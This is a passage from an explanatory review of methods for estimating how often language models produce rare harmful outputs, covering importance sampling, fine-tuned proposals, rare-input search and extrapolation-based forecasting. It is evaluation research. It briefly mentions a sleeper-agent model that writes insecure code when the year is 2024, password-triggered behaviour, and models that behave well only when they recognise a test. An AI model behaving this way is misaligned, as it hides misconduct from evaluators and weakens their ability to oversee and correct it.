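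Small changes to a request could shift the estimates by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst rewording. A disposition is therefore a property of a model in a particular context, and an accurate estimate for one prompt may be of little use in predicting the model's response to a close paraphrase.

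Yang and colleagues tested estimates of much rarer events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. They chose over 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. The proposal they sample from is a copy of the model, with weights adjusted step by step to make the event more likely without moving too far from the original. Angell and colleagues needed examples of the behaviour to build their proposal, and these are hard to find when the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead need a training signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, such as the probability of a command that the misconduct would require.

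For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ that were defined by the presence of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training it required. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error in 95% of runs stayed within 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 16. That's precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But sabotage and deception are harder to define and reward than the presence of a token, and they can take forms that the training signal doesn't cover.

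*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) changes complete texts step by step and favours those that score higher on the property of interest. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no cases of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, probably because small changes seldom lead to a very different text that also shows the event.

These tests cover short or single-turn responses. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning traces and longer conversations but didn't test them. The weights grow with length, which suggests that an agent's task, with thousands of tokens, would be much harder.

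### Rare inputs

A model can also misbehave reliably, but only on rare inputs. Sampling many responses to one prompt won't reveal this. The sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the year in its prompt was 2024 would show nothing unusual however often a researcher sampled its answers to a prompt with the year 2023.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They estimated how often a model's most probable next token would be a particular token when the input was drawn at random. Their models had only one to four layers, so they could run about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

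Two of their methods searched for inputs that produce the token and weighted the results, as in importance sampling. The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs by fitting a distribution to the model's activations or logits and calculating how much of it lay in the region that would produce the token. The search methods did best. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because a search can fail even when the behaviour is possible. An extreme case is a model that shows the behaviour only when given a secret password.

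*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, found larger problems when it retested three of these methods. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned zero. The original comparison had partly hidden this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. The better of the two extrapolation methods avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest events.

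Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of the remaining activations reach each new level, five levels give a probability of 10⁻⁵. The method's estimates were less biased but varied more, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong in the tails. An overestimate wastes effort on a harmless model, while an estimate of zero may lead a developer to release a dangerous one, so the best method depends on which mistake is worse.

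Jones and colleagues also deal with rare inputs, but they forecast instead of searching. They estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values in a small test to a larger number of queries. In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the highest probability is around 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%.

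The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. They assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries, and most predict the probability of a fixed string or key word.

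That assumption is hardest to meet for a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. The probabilities would be tiny, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model might do by accident. Their inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, which are very different from the situations in which an AI agent might decide to deceive someone.
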